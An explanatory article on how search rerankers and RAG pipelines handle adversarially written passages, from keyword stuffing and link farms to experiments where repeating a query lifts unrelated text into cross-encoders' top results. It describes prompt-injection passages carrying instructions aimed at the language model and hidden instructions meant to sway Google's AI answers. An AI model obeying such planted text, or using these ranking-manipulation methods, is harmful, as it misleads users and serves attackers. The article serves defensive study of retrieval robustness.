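# Robustness of rerankers to adversarially written passages

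## What does a reranker score measure, and what counts as an adversarial passage?

A reranker is the model that makes the final selection of texts in many search engines and question-answering systems. A fast search first pulls candidate passages from a large collection. The reranker then scores each candidate against the user's query, more slowly and more accurately, and the system keeps the few that score highest. A person reads those passages in an ordinary search engine, while in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) a language model writes its answer from them. The quality of that answer therefore depends heavily on the selection, as Pandit, Mahendru and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval*.

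An adversarial passage is one that someone has written or altered to gain a rank, or an effect, that its honest content would not earn. Anyone who can add text to the collection may have a motive to make it score well. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) lists advertising, misinformation and malicious content as things an attacker might push into search results this way. Whether a reranker can tell such a passage from a genuine one depends on what its score measures, which is relevance, or how well the text appears to answer the query.

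### From the collection to the answer

*Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) described a question-answering pipeline with three stages. First, a standard search method retrieves perhaps a thousand documents. Nogueira and Cho used BM25, a formula that scores documents higher when the query's words occur in them often, giving rare words more weight. Second, a model that needs more computation rescores these documents. Third, the best ten or fifty go to the component that produces the answer. Because long documents fit badly into these models, RAG systems usually begin by cutting each document into short passages, or chunks, and search only those. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested chunks of 128, 256 and 512 characters.

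For a query *q*, the first-stage retriever scores every passage in the collection using a method that takes little compute, and returns the *n* best. The reranker computes a score *s*(*q*, *d*) for each passage *d* among those *n* and sorts them. The top *k* passages, where *k* is the cut-off, go on to the reader or the language model, and the system drops the rest. With *n* = 100 and *k* = 5, a passage at rank 6 has no more influence on the answer than a passage at rank 100. An attacker's passage must therefore rank in the top *n* at the first stage and in the top *k* after reranking.

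Many first-stage retrievers encode the query and the passage separately. An encoder *E* turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and the system compares *E*(*q*) with *E*(*d*) using a measure such as cosine similarity. Since *E*(*d*) does not depend on the query, the system can compute it once and store it, which makes searching millions of passages fast. The drawback is that the system must use the same passage vector for every query.

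A cross-encoder, the most common kind of neural reranker, takes the query and passage as a single input. Every word of the passage can interact with every word of the query, and a small output layer turns the result into one number, *s*(*q*, *d*). *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) says cross-encoders estimate relevance more accurately because of this interaction. Nogueira and Cho built theirs from BERT, a pre-trained language model, and limited its input to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), with at most 64 for the query. Its output is a probability that the passage is relevant. Pandit and colleagues describe another design, which trains the T5 language model to produce "true" or "false" for each query-passage pair and uses the probability of "true" as the score.

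A cross-encoder can't do any of this work before the query arrives. It needs one full run of the model for each candidate (*Transforming LLMs into Efficient Cross-Encoders via Knowledge Distillation for RAG Reranking*, 2026), so a collection of 8.8 million passages would require 8.8 million runs per query. Engineers therefore apply it to a shortlist.

### One passage at a time, or several

A cross-encoder of this kind is pointwise, meaning it scores each passage independently of the others. A general language model prompted to rank passages is called an LLM reranker, and it can also use other formats. Podolak, Janićijević and colleagues (2025) compare four of them in *Beyond Reproducibility*.

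- **Pointwise.** The prompt asks whether one passage answers the query, and the system ranks passages by the probability of "yes". This takes *n* model calls and needs access to the model's token probabilities, which rules out some commercial models.
- **Pairwise.** The prompt holds two passages and asks which is more relevant. Comparing every pair among 100 candidates takes 4,950 calls, though a sorting algorithm that looks only for the top *k* needs far fewer.
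- **Setwise.** The prompt holds a small group and asks for the single best passage. Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) introduced the format in *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking* to save calls.
- **Listwise.** The prompt holds a list and asks for the whole list in order. Where the list is too long for the model, the system slides a window along it and makes several passes.

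A pointwise score depends only on the query and the passage. In the other formats, an adversarial passage shares a prompt with competing passages, so an attacker can also use its text to affect how the model ranks them.

### What the training labels record

Cross-encoders learn to score relevance mostly from labelled examples, very often from one dataset, *MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016). To build it, Microsoft sampled about a million real questions from Bing's search logs and used Bing to retrieve about ten passages for each. Human editors read the passages, wrote an answer based only on them, and marked the ones they had used; these marks became the relevance labels.

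Editors did not have to mark every passage that contained the answer, and Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2020) note in *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* that the data often has one positive label per query and no negative ones. Anyone training a reranker must therefore supply the negatives. Nogueira and Cho drew them from the thousand passages that BM25 returned. *Rank-DistiLLM* (2024) describes a stricter method, in which a strong retriever fetches 200 passages for each query and seven of them, picked at random, go into the training set as "hard negatives", passages that look close to the query but are unlabelled.

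Training then adjusts the model to minimise a loss. With one marked passage *d*⁺ in a set *D* that also holds the negatives, a common choice is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)}}{\sum_{d \in D} e^{s(q,d)}}$$

If all eight passages score the same, the loss is log 8, or about 2.08. It falls towards zero as the marked passage's score rises above the other seven. Nogueira and Cho used a different formula, which pushes the probability towards 1 for relevant passages and towards 0 for the rest, but it also takes a query, some passages, and a label on each passage that records whether an editor used it.

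That objective does not reward truth, reliable sources or honest intent. If an editor had written a wrong answer from a wrong passage, the passage would still have received a positive label. The MS MARCO files include each document's web address, but the cross-encoders described here take only the text of the query and the passage as input. The data also does not record whether a passage was written with honest intent.

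Most positive passages are probably still true, because Bing had already chosen the passages, which presumably kept out much of the worst spam, and Microsoft audited the editors' answers for accuracy as they came in. A model could therefore learn that relevant passages tend to be written the way reliable pages are written. But it would learn this from ordinary web text. An attacker can imitate that style, and the hard negatives contain few passages, if any, written to fool the model.

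### Five passages about the Forth Bridge

Suppose a user asks, "In what year did the Forth Bridge open?" The railway bridge opened in 1890. The first-stage retriever returns five passages, and only passage A is free of manipulation.

The last column of the table gives each passage's grade on the scale that Craswell and colleagues used for TREC, the annual Text Retrieval Conference. A passage gets 3 if it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer; 2 if it has some answer, which may be unclear or "hidden amongst extraneous information"; 1 if it is related to the query but does not answer it; and 0 if it is unrelated. *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (2026) uses the same scale, with language models assigning the grades.

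| | Content | Kind of passage | Grade from the text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A short history of the bridge that gives 1890 | Genuine | 3 |
| B | "Forth Bridge", "year" and "open" over and over, with no date | Keyword stuffing | 0 |
| C | The correct year, then an advertisement for a hotel | Content injection | 2 |
| D | A fluent short history that gives 1910 | False-answer passage | 3 |
| E | The correct year, then an instruction aimed at the language model | Prompt injection | 2 |

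A perfect judge of relevance should reject B. A lenient assessor might give it a 1 for being on the subject, but *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) treats both 0 and 1 as irrelevant for measures that need binary labels. A perfect judge has no reason to reject C or E, because both answer the question and the extra text lowers their grade by one at most. A system designer may have strong security reasons to keep E away from the language model, but the relevance scale doesn't measure security.

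Passage D is hard to grade. It is dedicated to the query and contains what looks like the exact answer. If "the exact answer" means the correct answer, a judge who knew the date would mark D down, using knowledge from outside the passage. A reranker might do something similar, since the date 1890 may have appeared in its language model's pre-training data, but training on relevance labels does not require this.

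A perfect judge of relevance would therefore stop one of the four adversarial passages. Better training also cannot enable a model that computes its score from the query and the passage alone to distinguish an adversarial passage from an identically worded honest one. If a careless local historian had written passage D in good faith, it would not be adversarial by the definition given earlier, but the model would give it the same score. Telling the two apart requires a provenance signal, which is evidence from outside the text, such as who published it and when.

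The table leaves out a form of content injection in which the attacker inserts the query itself into a passage about something else. Tamber and colleagues study this form, as well as attacks in which a program searches for small edits, such as a swapped letter or a replaced word, that raise the score of an irrelevant passage. Corpus poisoning usually means getting any such text into the collection so that the system retrieves it and its output changes. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for documents that act as misleading evidence, like D, and treats documents that contain instructions, like E, separately as prompt injection.

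### What the attacker can reach, and what the attacker wants

Tran and colleagues assume that, at a realistic minimum, an attacker can add documents to the collection but cannot read or delete existing ones. If a system draws on public websites, anyone who can edit one of their pages has this much access. Beyond this, studies differ in how much access to the ranking model they give the attacker.

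An attacker with full access (often called "white-box") has the model's parameters and can calculate which change of wording would raise the score most. An attacker with access only to scores ("black-box") submits text, looks at the resulting score or ranking, and improves the text by trial and error. An attacker with no access has to write a passage that ought to do well without testing it on the target. In practice these categories overlap, because an attacker can practise on a stand-in model. Nie and colleagues assume in their main setting that the attacker holds open models of the same family as the target. This is plausible, since the physics system mentioned above reranks with ms-marco-MiniLM-L-6-v2, which anyone can download. An attacker who guessed the name would have full access to a copy of the reranker.

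Attackers also have different goals. The hotel behind passage C wants exposure, so a high rank is enough, because the hotel gains as soon as people read the passage. Whoever planted D wants a wrong answer, so the passage has to rank above the cut-off and the language model has to use it instead of passage A. Whoever wrote E wants control of the model, which requires both a high rank and a model that treats a sentence in a document as a command.

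### Measuring success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how a study defined that goal. When Tamber and colleagues edit an irrelevant passage, they count a success if it ranks first. When they insert a stray sentence into a relevant passage, they count any rise in the score. If the hotel advertisement lifted passage C from 0.90 to 0.91, the attack would succeed by the second rule even if the passage's rank did not change. Nie and colleagues count a success only when the system's final answer matches the one the attacker wanted, so an attack using passage D could fail even if the passage ranked first. ASR also depends on how long the attacker searches. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits and found that allowing fewer can make a model look misleadingly robust.

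The hit rate in the top *k* is the share of queries for which at least one passage of a given kind, relevant or adversarial, ranks in the top *k*. If an adversarial passage reaches the top 3 for four queries out of ten, the adversarial hit rate at 3 is 0.4. The relevant and adversarial hit rates can both be high at once. For example, if the reranker orders the bridge passages D, A, C, E, B, the top 3 contains one genuine passage and two adversarial ones.

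The third measure, nDCG@10, describes how well the first ten results are ordered. In one common version, each passage contributes its grade divided by a discount that grows with its rank *i*:

$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\text{grade}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Dividing the sum by its value for the best possible order gives nDCG@10, a number between 0 and 1. The order D, A, C, E, B has grades 3, 3, 2, 2, 0, which is already the best possible order, so its nDCG@10 is exactly 1 even though the false passage, D, is first. If the stuffed passage B jumps to first place and the others each move down one, the sum falls from 6.75 to 5.03 and nDCG@10 drops to 0.74. Ranking the false passage first would lower the score only if the assessors checked the date and gave D a zero, in which case the original order would score 0.71.

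Craswell and colleagues used nDCG@10 as the main measure in their 2019 evaluation. On passages, the best system built on a pre-trained language model scored 37.4% higher than the best traditional one, which is a good reason to use such models for ranking. The assessors graded passages for relevance, on a scale that had no way to record whether a passage was false or had been planted.

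## How did web search come to resist keyword stuffing and link farms?

Web search engines dealt with adversarial pages long before neural rerankers existed. A high ranking brings visitors, and sales for commercial sites, so some site owners build pages for the ranking formula instead of for readers. *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets* (Cormack, Smucker and Clarke, 2010) distinguishes self-promotion, such as stuffing a page with keywords, from mutual promotion, such as a link farm, a group of many plausible-looking pages that link to one another. Engineers fought both, partly by analysing the text more closely and partly by using evidence from outside it. A reranker usually has only the text, so it matters how much of the resistance came from text analysis alone.

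### Repeating a word

BM25, the word-matching formula, already limits what a spammer gains by repetition. Without its correction for length, it scores a text *d* for a query *q* as

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,\text{tf}}{\text{tf}+k_1}$$

Here tf is the number of times the query word *t* occurs in the text, idf(*t*) is a weight that is larger for rarer words, and *k*₁ sets how quickly the returns from repetition diminish. With the common setting *k*₁ = 1.2, the fraction becomes 2.2·tf/(tf + 1.2), which is always below 2.2. One occurrence gives 1.00, five give 1.77 and fifty give 2.15.

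The stuffed passage B about the Forth Bridge might contain "Forth", "Bridge", "year" and "open" fifty times each, while the genuine passage A contains the first two words five times each and the other two once each. If all four words carry equal weight, counting them would give B 200 points and A 12. BM25 gives B 8.59 and A 5.55. Saturation cuts B's score from nearly seventeen times A's to about one and a half times, but B still scores higher. The length correction in the full formula lowers the scores of texts that are longer than average, which penalizes a bloated web page but has little effect in a RAG system that cuts its documents into chunks of similar size.

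Saturation also gives spammers a reason to use many different words. One word repeated fifty times scores 2.15, while three different query words used once each score 3.00, so a spammer can match many queries with almost no effort by adding a long list of popular words. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) gives the example of a pornography site that adds thousands of invisible keywords on other subjects to its home page so that people searching for those subjects find the site.

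Spammers can also exploit the formula by copying. Passage A would get the same score if someone copied it word for word onto a site that sells hotel rooms.

### What a link farm gains

Links gave search engines a kind of evidence that a page's author could not simply type into the page. PageRank, the best-known measure of this kind, gives each page *j* a score for importance that does not depend on any query:

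$$p_j = c\sum_{i \to j}\frac{p_i}{\text{out}(i)} + \frac{1-c}{N}$$

The sum runs over the pages *i* that link to *j*, out(*i*) is the number of links on page *i*, and *N* is the number of pages on the web. The damping factor *c* is usually 0.85, so each page passes on 85% of its score, divided equally among its links. Every page also receives a fixed amount, (1−*c*)/*N*, even if no page links to it. If every page has at least one outgoing link, the scores add up to 1 and the average score is 1/*N*.

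A spammer can create pages and point their links anywhere. Suppose the spammer controls a target page with score *p*₀ and *M* boosting pages. Every boosting page links only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Links from pages outside the farm also bring in a total score λ. Each boosting page then has the score

$$p_b = \frac{c\,p_0}{M} + \frac{1-c}{N}$$

and the target has

$$p_0 = c\lambda + cM\,p_b + \frac{1-c}{N}$$

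Putting the first equation into the second gives *p*₀ = *c*λ + *c*²*p*₀ + (1−*c*)(*cM*+1)/*N*, and solving for *p*₀ gives

$$p_0 = \frac{1}{1-c^2}\left[c\lambda + \frac{(1-c)(cM+1)}{N}\right]$$

With no outside links, this simplifies to (*cM*+1)/((1+*c*)*N*). For *c* = 0.85, a farm of 100 boosting pages raises its target's score to 46/*N*, and a farm of 1,000 raises it to 460/*N*. A page that nobody links to scores 0.15/*N*, about 3,000 times less than the target of the larger farm. Without the target's links back to the boosting pages, the 1,000 pages would raise its score only to 128/*N*, because the score would leave the farm after a single step.

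*Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) gives the same formula, with *k* in place of *M*, and proves that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. Each further page adds 0.46/*N* to that score, so the gain never levels off, unlike the word factor in BM25. The only limits are the price of domain names and hosting, and the spammer's time.

Spammers can gain more by cooperating. If the owners of two 1,000-page farms link their targets to each other and remove the links back to the boosting pages, each target's PageRank rises from 460/*N* to 851/*N*, according to Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's formula.

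The λ term shows how much a link from a high-scoring page can help the target. If a page with a score of 1,000/*N* has ten outgoing links and one points to the target, that link contributes λ = 100/*N* and adds 306/*N* to the target's score, as much as 667 more boosting pages would. Spammers looked for such links in web directories and on unmoderated bulletin boards, where they could post without owning the site.

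### Starting from pages a person has checked

Apart from λ, the farm's whole gain comes from the fixed amount that PageRank gives every page regardless of its links. TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina developed with Jan Pedersen of Yahoo a year earlier, withholds that amount from all but a few pages that a person has checked. The method relies on what Gyöngyi and colleagues call approximate isolation, the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. It works in four steps.

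1. Run PageRank on the web with every link reversed. This favours pages from which a reader can reach many others, which makes them useful starting points.
2. Have an expert inspect the highest-ranked of these pages and decide which are good.
3. Divide a starting score of 1 equally among the good pages, called seeds, and give every other page zero.
4. Spread the trust along links. In each round a page passes on 85% of its trust, split equally among its links, and the seeds receive the remaining 15% in place of the fixed amount that PageRank gives to everyone.

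Trust therefore shrinks with distance from the seed and with the number of links on each page. If a seed and the pages it links to have ten links each, a page two links away receives 0.085 × 0.085, or about 0.7%, of the seed's score by that route.

Gyöngyi and colleagues worked through an example with four good pages and three bad ones. The expert inspected pages 2, 4 and 5 and rejected page 5 as spam, so pages 2 and 4 became the seeds. After 20 rounds, the seeds had the highest scores, 0.18 and 0.15. But page 5 came next with 0.13, ahead of the good page 3 with 0.12, because page 4 linked to it. Page 1, which was also good, scored zero because no page linked to it. The example shows the method's two main weaknesses. A spammer can gain trust by tricking a good site into linking to a spam page, and an honest page without incoming links receives no trust.

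They ran the real test on the pages that the AltaVista search engine had indexed by August 2003, which they grouped into 31 million sites. Step 1 turned up a great deal of spam, partly because spammers had copied an entire web directory to make their sites look like useful sources of links. They therefore dropped candidates that no major directory listed. Of the 1,250 sites they then inspected by hand, they kept only 178 as seeds, each controlled by an identifiable organisation such as a university, government body or company.

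To evaluate TrustRank, the researchers divided the sites into 20 buckets by PageRank, each holding 5% of the total PageRank score, and sampled 50 sites from each. The first author judged the samples and found 748 usable sites, of which 613 were good and 135 were spam. Almost 20% of the usable sample sites in the second PageRank bucket were spam, and the share reached 50% in buckets 9 and 10. When the researchers formed buckets of the same sizes by TrustRank, the top five contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank bucket fell by an average of seven buckets under TrustRank.

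The advantage was much smaller further down the ranking. Of the sampled sites in the top ten TrustRank buckets, 86% were good, only modestly more than the 82% in the whole sample. Those buckets contained 55% of the sample's good sites. TrustRank could not rank the sites at the bottom, because more than a third of all sites, over 13 million, had no incoming links and a trust score of zero. This did little harm in a web search engine, where such sites ranked low anyway.

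The link-farm formula also shows why TrustRank works against large farms. Because TrustRank gives the farm's pages no fixed amount of score, the target's score becomes *c*λ/(1−*c*²), where λ is now the trust coming in from outside. This score doesn't depend on the number of boosting pages, so a spammer with 10,000 of them does no better than one with ten. Spammers still have a strong incentive to obtain links from trusted sites, because the farm multiplies incoming trust by about three.

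Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina used the same idea to find farms. They computed each site's PageRank normally, then again with the fixed amount going only to sites known to be good, and flagged sites that lost most of their score in the second run. They flagged 25,000 of the 31 million sites and found that about 95% of the flagged sites were targets of very large farms. This precision is good, but it does not show what share of all farms the method found.

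### Spam that shows in the text

Text remained useful as evidence alongside link analysis. In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) measured how much spam a program could find mainly from a page's content. They hand-labelled 17,168 English pages chosen at random from a crawl by MSN Search, Microsoft's search engine at the time, and judged 2,364 (13.8%) to be spam.

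Many of these pages had unusual statistics. Repetitive text, for instance, compresses well because a compression program can replace each repeated stretch with a short reference to an earlier copy. Of the sampled pages that shrank to a quarter of their size or less, 70% were spam. Most sampled pages with titles of 24 words or more were also spam. Ntoulas and colleagues also measured how common each page's three-word sequences were in the whole collection. Spam was frequent at both extremes, probably because some spam repeats itself and some consists of random words.

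Compression, the best single feature, found only 27.9% of the spam. Ntoulas and colleagues then combined all the features in a decision tree, a classifier that sorts pages through a series of threshold tests. They trained ten trees in turn, giving more weight each time to pages that earlier trees had misclassified. Together, the trees found 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages (86.2%) and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate ones.

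Ntoulas and colleagues tested their classifier on pages held out from training, but all the pages came from one crawl, and the spammers had written theirs without knowing about the classifier. These figures therefore don't measure resistance to an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence. The researchers expected accuracy to fall as spammers adapted, and pointed out that anyone could fool some of the features by adding common words. They hoped to make effective spam cost more to produce than genuine content, which would discourage most spammers even if some spam got through.

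Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, in *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, looked for statistical outliers in the text of pages and in other features, such as links and host names. Machine-made link farms often contain far more pages with exactly the same number of links than chance would produce, and most of the outliers the researchers found this way were spam. Long host names with many dashes and digits were another sign of spam.

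Cormack and colleagues measured how removing spam affects search results. They used ClueWeb09, a crawl of about a billion web pages from early 2009, which TREC used for its web search task that year. Across the systems that searched the full English part, on average only 25% of the top ten results were relevant. The researchers also examined 756 pages from the top ten results for 67 test queries of their own, and they judged 612 of them, or 81%, to be spam.

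Cormack and colleagues built a very simple spam filter. It broke the first 35,000 bytes of each page into overlapping four-byte sequences and learned a weight for each sequence, positive if it was typical of spam. The sum of the weights was the page's spam score. The filter did not analyse links, and an ordinary PC scored all 503.9 million English pages in about 48 hours. Besides the visible text, its input included the page's markup and the technical headers the crawler had saved.

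They trained the filter on three different sets of examples:

- **An older collection.** This set had 767 spam pages and 7,474 others from British websites, crawled in 2006.
- **Popular searches.** They took the 1,000 most popular queries of 2008, starting with "britney spears", and labelled the top ten results for each as spam without looking at them. For genuine pages they used 10,000 that the volunteer-edited Open Directory listed.
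- **Hand labels.** These were the 756 pages they had judged themselves, in 2 hours and 20 minutes.

On separately labelled pages, the average of the three filters reached an AUC of 0.95. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen spam page gets a higher spam score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The filter trained on the older British pages reached 0.94 by itself, which suggests that much of the spam from 2009 still resembled spam from 2006.

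Removing the pages that the spam filter scored worst improved nearly every system in the TREC task, whereas removing pages at random had little effect. For the full English collection, results were best, on average, when the filter discarded 70% of the pages. Filtering raised the share of relevant results in one basic system's top ten from 8% to an estimated 44%, which took it from the worst in the task to better than the best unfiltered system. Moving likely spam down the ranking instead of deleting it also helped, raising the average share of relevant pages in the top 30 from 26% to 39%.

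This success depended partly on how Cormack and colleagues defined spam, which included any junk page unlikely to be relevant to a query that might retrieve it, whatever its author intended. Filtering out such pages improves relevance almost by definition. It helps much less against a well-written page that answers the query wrongly, like passage D with its false opening date.

### Mass-produced pages, hidden text and AI answers

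Search engines also set rules for site owners and penalise those who break them. In March 2024, Google added three spam policies, on expired domains, scaled content and site reputation (Google, 2024). The expired-domain policy covers people who buy a lapsed web address to exploit its former owner's reputation, for example by putting casino pages on what used to be a school's site. Scaled content abuse means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) notes that this policy applies whether AI, people or both write the pages. The rule therefore depends on the pages' purpose and their value to readers, neither of which is measured by a classifier that looks for clumsy or repetitive wording.

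Site reputation abuse is a newer form of the borrowed reputation in the link-farm formula. A medical website might host a third party's page about the "best casinos", which then ranks well because of the website's standing. This can work because Google generally presumes that even a new page matches the quality of the rest of its domain, according to its current policy. Google's reviewers consider who wrote such a page, whether it resembles the rest of the site, and whether copies appear elsewhere. They can then penalise the page outside the European Economic Area, while inside it Google may instead rank that part of the site on its own merits.

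Google's rules on hidden text cover white text on a white background, text positioned off the screen, and text with a font size of zero. A search engine can look for hidden text by comparing what a visitor sees with what the page file contains. A RAG system that extracts only the words from a page discards their colour, position and font size, so the reranker receives hidden words in the same form as visible ones.

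In May 2026 Google extended its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search engine, which appear in AI Overviews and AI Mode (Corbeels, 2026, *Google AI Spam Policy*). As before, offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. According to highload.tech's *Google почне карати сайти за маніпуляції зі штучним інтелектом*, site owners had tried to influence these answers with biased lists of recommendations and with hidden instructions for the language model to treat a site as authoritative.

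In the best-known demonstration, a BBC journalist used tricks of this kind early in the year to get Google's AI to name him the best hot-dog eater in technology journalism, as Webmasto's *Google arama sonuçlarında yapay zeka temizliğine başladı* also recounts. This shows that such manipulation can succeed, but his page probably had little competition, because few honest pages, if any, rank technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs. This single success doesn't show how often such tricks work on ordinary questions, where many established pages compete.

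A policy also does not show how often Google catches offenders. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, points to a Cornell Tech paper on why manipulation of AI answers is hard to stop at the source. In October, Montti (2026), in *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*, reported that Google had extended its guidelines to a new category of spam in user-generated content, the material visitors post on other people's sites. Measuring the effect of such rules would require planting pages on many questions, counting how often the answers changed, and repeating the test after enforcement began. The ClueWeb09 study ran a comparable test on ordinary rankings, using thousands of judged results and a random control.

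### What carries over to a document store

Search engines learned to cope with web spam, but this is a reason to expect the same of rerankers only where a RAG system has the evidence that search engines had. The table compares three common sources of passages: private document stores, such as a company's internal files; recently published web pages; and files that users upload.

| Defence | Evidence used | Private store | New web page | User upload |
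|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 saturation | Word counts | Available | Available | Available |
| Text classifier | Wording, repetition, markup | Available, though markup may be gone | Available | Available, though markup may be gone |
| PageRank | Links from other pages | Few or no links | Usually no links yet | No links |
| TrustRank | Links and hand-checked sites | Few links to carry trust | Usually no links yet | No links |
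| Outlier detection | Host names, link counts | Mostly missing | Host name | Mostly missing |
| Site reputation and human review | Past pages, authorship, copies elsewhere | Authors and edit history, if the store keeps them | The site's record, if it has one | The account's record, if it has one |

Saturation is the only defence that uses the words alone, though the text classifiers used little else. The other four defences depend mainly on evidence outside the text, most importantly links. If the documents in a private store don't link to one another, TrustRank gives zero trust to every document except the seeds, so it can't rank the non-seed documents against each other.

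However, a private document store can have better provenance signals than the web. A company may know which employee wrote a file, when, and who has changed it since, whereas a web search engine has to guess who wrote a page. These records would help only if the system kept them with each passage when it split the documents, and used them in ranking.

Text filters also have less to remove from a clean collection. One system in the ClueWeb09 study returned only Wikipedia pages, and filtering slightly lowered the estimated share of relevant results in its top ten, from 35% to 34%. A company that has just built a document store from its own manuals would probably see a similar result and might conclude that it didn't need a filter. That would change if an outsider could add documents.

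Someone attacking a small document store may also need only one passage that matches a single question, because few other passages compete for it. The owner of a link farm, by contrast, had to pay for thousands of pages to outrank established sites. A single passage would not create large-scale patterns, such as thousands of pages with the same number of links.

A text classifier of the 2006 kind would probably flag Forth Bridge passage B for its repetition. The false history in D has ordinary sentences, an ordinary length and no unusual repetition, so nothing in it would trigger the same classifier. A link-based defence might stop D if it came from an unknown site. But if someone had added it to a respected local-history site that lets visitors edit pages, the site's reputation would count in its favour.

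## Do neural rerankers still fall for stuffed and padded text?

Passage B, the text about the Forth Bridge, is stuffed with keywords, and a spam classifier would give it a low score. Experiments on four cross-encoders show that these neural rerankers often rank such text highly. Adding three copies of the query to an unrelated passage lifted it into the top five in roughly half of all cases. General language models that grade passages one at a time are much harder to fool with repeated words. But like cross-encoders, they tend to score a relevant passage highly even after someone has added an unrelated sentence to it.

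### How the main experiment worked

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, ran the broadest test of these attacks. They took the queries from TREC's 2019 and 2020 deep learning tracks, which use the MS MARCO passages, and built adversarial passages from three kinds of base text:

- random passages from MS MARCO, which had nothing to do with the query;
- scrambled words, which they drew at random from the whole collection;
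- relevant passages, meaning the one that each model scored highest for the query or, in a separate test, one that GPT-4o wrote to answer it.

They inserted either the whole query or only its keywords, up to three times, into the random and scrambled texts. They inserted unrelated sentences, also from MS MARCO, into the relevant passages. The average MS MARCO passage has 3.5 sentences, so one added sentence makes up a little over a fifth of the lengthened passage. They also varied whether they inserted text at the start, middle or end.

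The four rerankers, all pointwise, were MiniLM (33 million parameters), MonoT5-base (220 million), MonoT5-large (770 million) and RankT5-base. The MonoT5 models use the design described earlier, in which the score is the probability that the model outputs "true". Tamber and Lin ranked each adversarial passage among the top 100 BM25 passages and counted how often it came first and how often it reached the top five.

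They also asked two language models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B, to grade the passages from 0 to 3 on the TREC scale. The models graded each passage separately, so their grades show how a language model assesses relevance but do not translate directly into ranks.

### Repeating the query

The table shows how often an irrelevant passage ranked highly when it began with the query. Each cell gives the percentage of cases in which the passage ranked first, then the percentage in which it ranked in the top five.

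| Reranker | Query once, random passage | Query three times, random passage | Query three times, scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 13.0 / 36.9 | 24.7 / 50.9 | 20.2 / 48.0 |
| MonoT5-base | 7.6 / 26.6 | 29.3 / 61.2 | 32.8 / 65.6 |
| MonoT5-large | 4.5 / 25.6 | 27.2 / 57.1 | 39.0 / 72.8 |
| RankT5-base | 1.9 / 8.5 | 15.7 / 42.5 | 23.3 / 51.8 |

Repetition helped the attacker. For MonoT5-base, a second copy of the query raised the share of first-place rankings from 7.6% to 23.1%, and a third raised it to 29.3%. The gains shrink with each copy, much as they do in BM25. Keywords alone also worked, but less well than the full query. The closest match to passage B is three copies of the keywords in front of scrambled words, which reached the top five in 37% to 48% of cases, depending on the reranker.

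Scrambled words did better than real passages with all three T5-based rerankers, which is odd because these models are usually sensitive to word order. *ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) measured this sensitivity by altering about 9,000 passages and comparing the scores before and after. Each comparison counted as +1 if the score rose by more than the typical gap between neighbouring results in the top ten, −1 if it fell by more than that gap, and 0 otherwise. Shuffling a passage's words gave an average of −0.38 for a BERT cross-encoder and −0.72 for a MonoT5-type T5 reranker.

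In another test, they replaced the whole passage with the text of the query. The averages were +0.98 for BERT and +0.67 for T5, so the query alone usually outscored the passage, even though it contained no answer. A scrambled text with the query in front may therefore score well because little else in it affects the score. Tamber and Lin similarly suggest that inserted words influence the model more when the text has no coherent context.

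The query's position also mattered. A single copy at the start of a random passage put the passage in MonoT5-base's top five 26.6% of the time, compared with 15.3% for a copy in the middle and 3.7% for one at the end. MiniLM and MonoT5-large showed the same order, while RankT5-base was most vulnerable to a query in the middle. The start may have worked best in the other three models because many legitimate web pages use a question as a heading and answer it underneath. A reranker trained on such pages could learn that a passage opening with the query probably answers it.

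### Other collections and better starting points

These figures probably understate the risk for specialised collections. Tamber and Lin repeated the simplest attack, one copy of the query in front of a random passage, on five other datasets. MonoT5-large had ranked such passages first in under 5% of cases for the TREC queries, but it did so in 14.8% of cases on TREC-COVID (biomedical papers), 50.8% on NFCorpus (medicine), 74.6% on FiQA (finance), 85.2% on SciFact and 98.9% on CLIMATE-FEVER.

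Tamber and Lin point out that the queries in SciFact and CLIMATE-FEVER are claims, not questions. A passage that repeats a claim word for word can easily look like evidence for it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because FiQA's queries are not claims of this kind. Training may also play a part, since MonoT5 was trained on MS MARCO and its scores may be less reliable on other kinds of text. For a company that uses such a reranker on its own technical documents, the results from these datasets are more relevant than those from the TREC queries.

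On the TREC queries, GPT-4o rarely gave high grades to passages stuffed with repeated words. In every version of the attack, at most 0.2% of these passages received the top grade and at most 1% received a 2 or higher. Llama-3.1 also graded most of them low, with one exception. When the keywords came after scrambled words, it gave 22.3% of the texts at least a 2. Llama-3.1 did worse on SciFact, where it gave at least a 2 to 25.3% of random passages with one copy of the claim placed in front.

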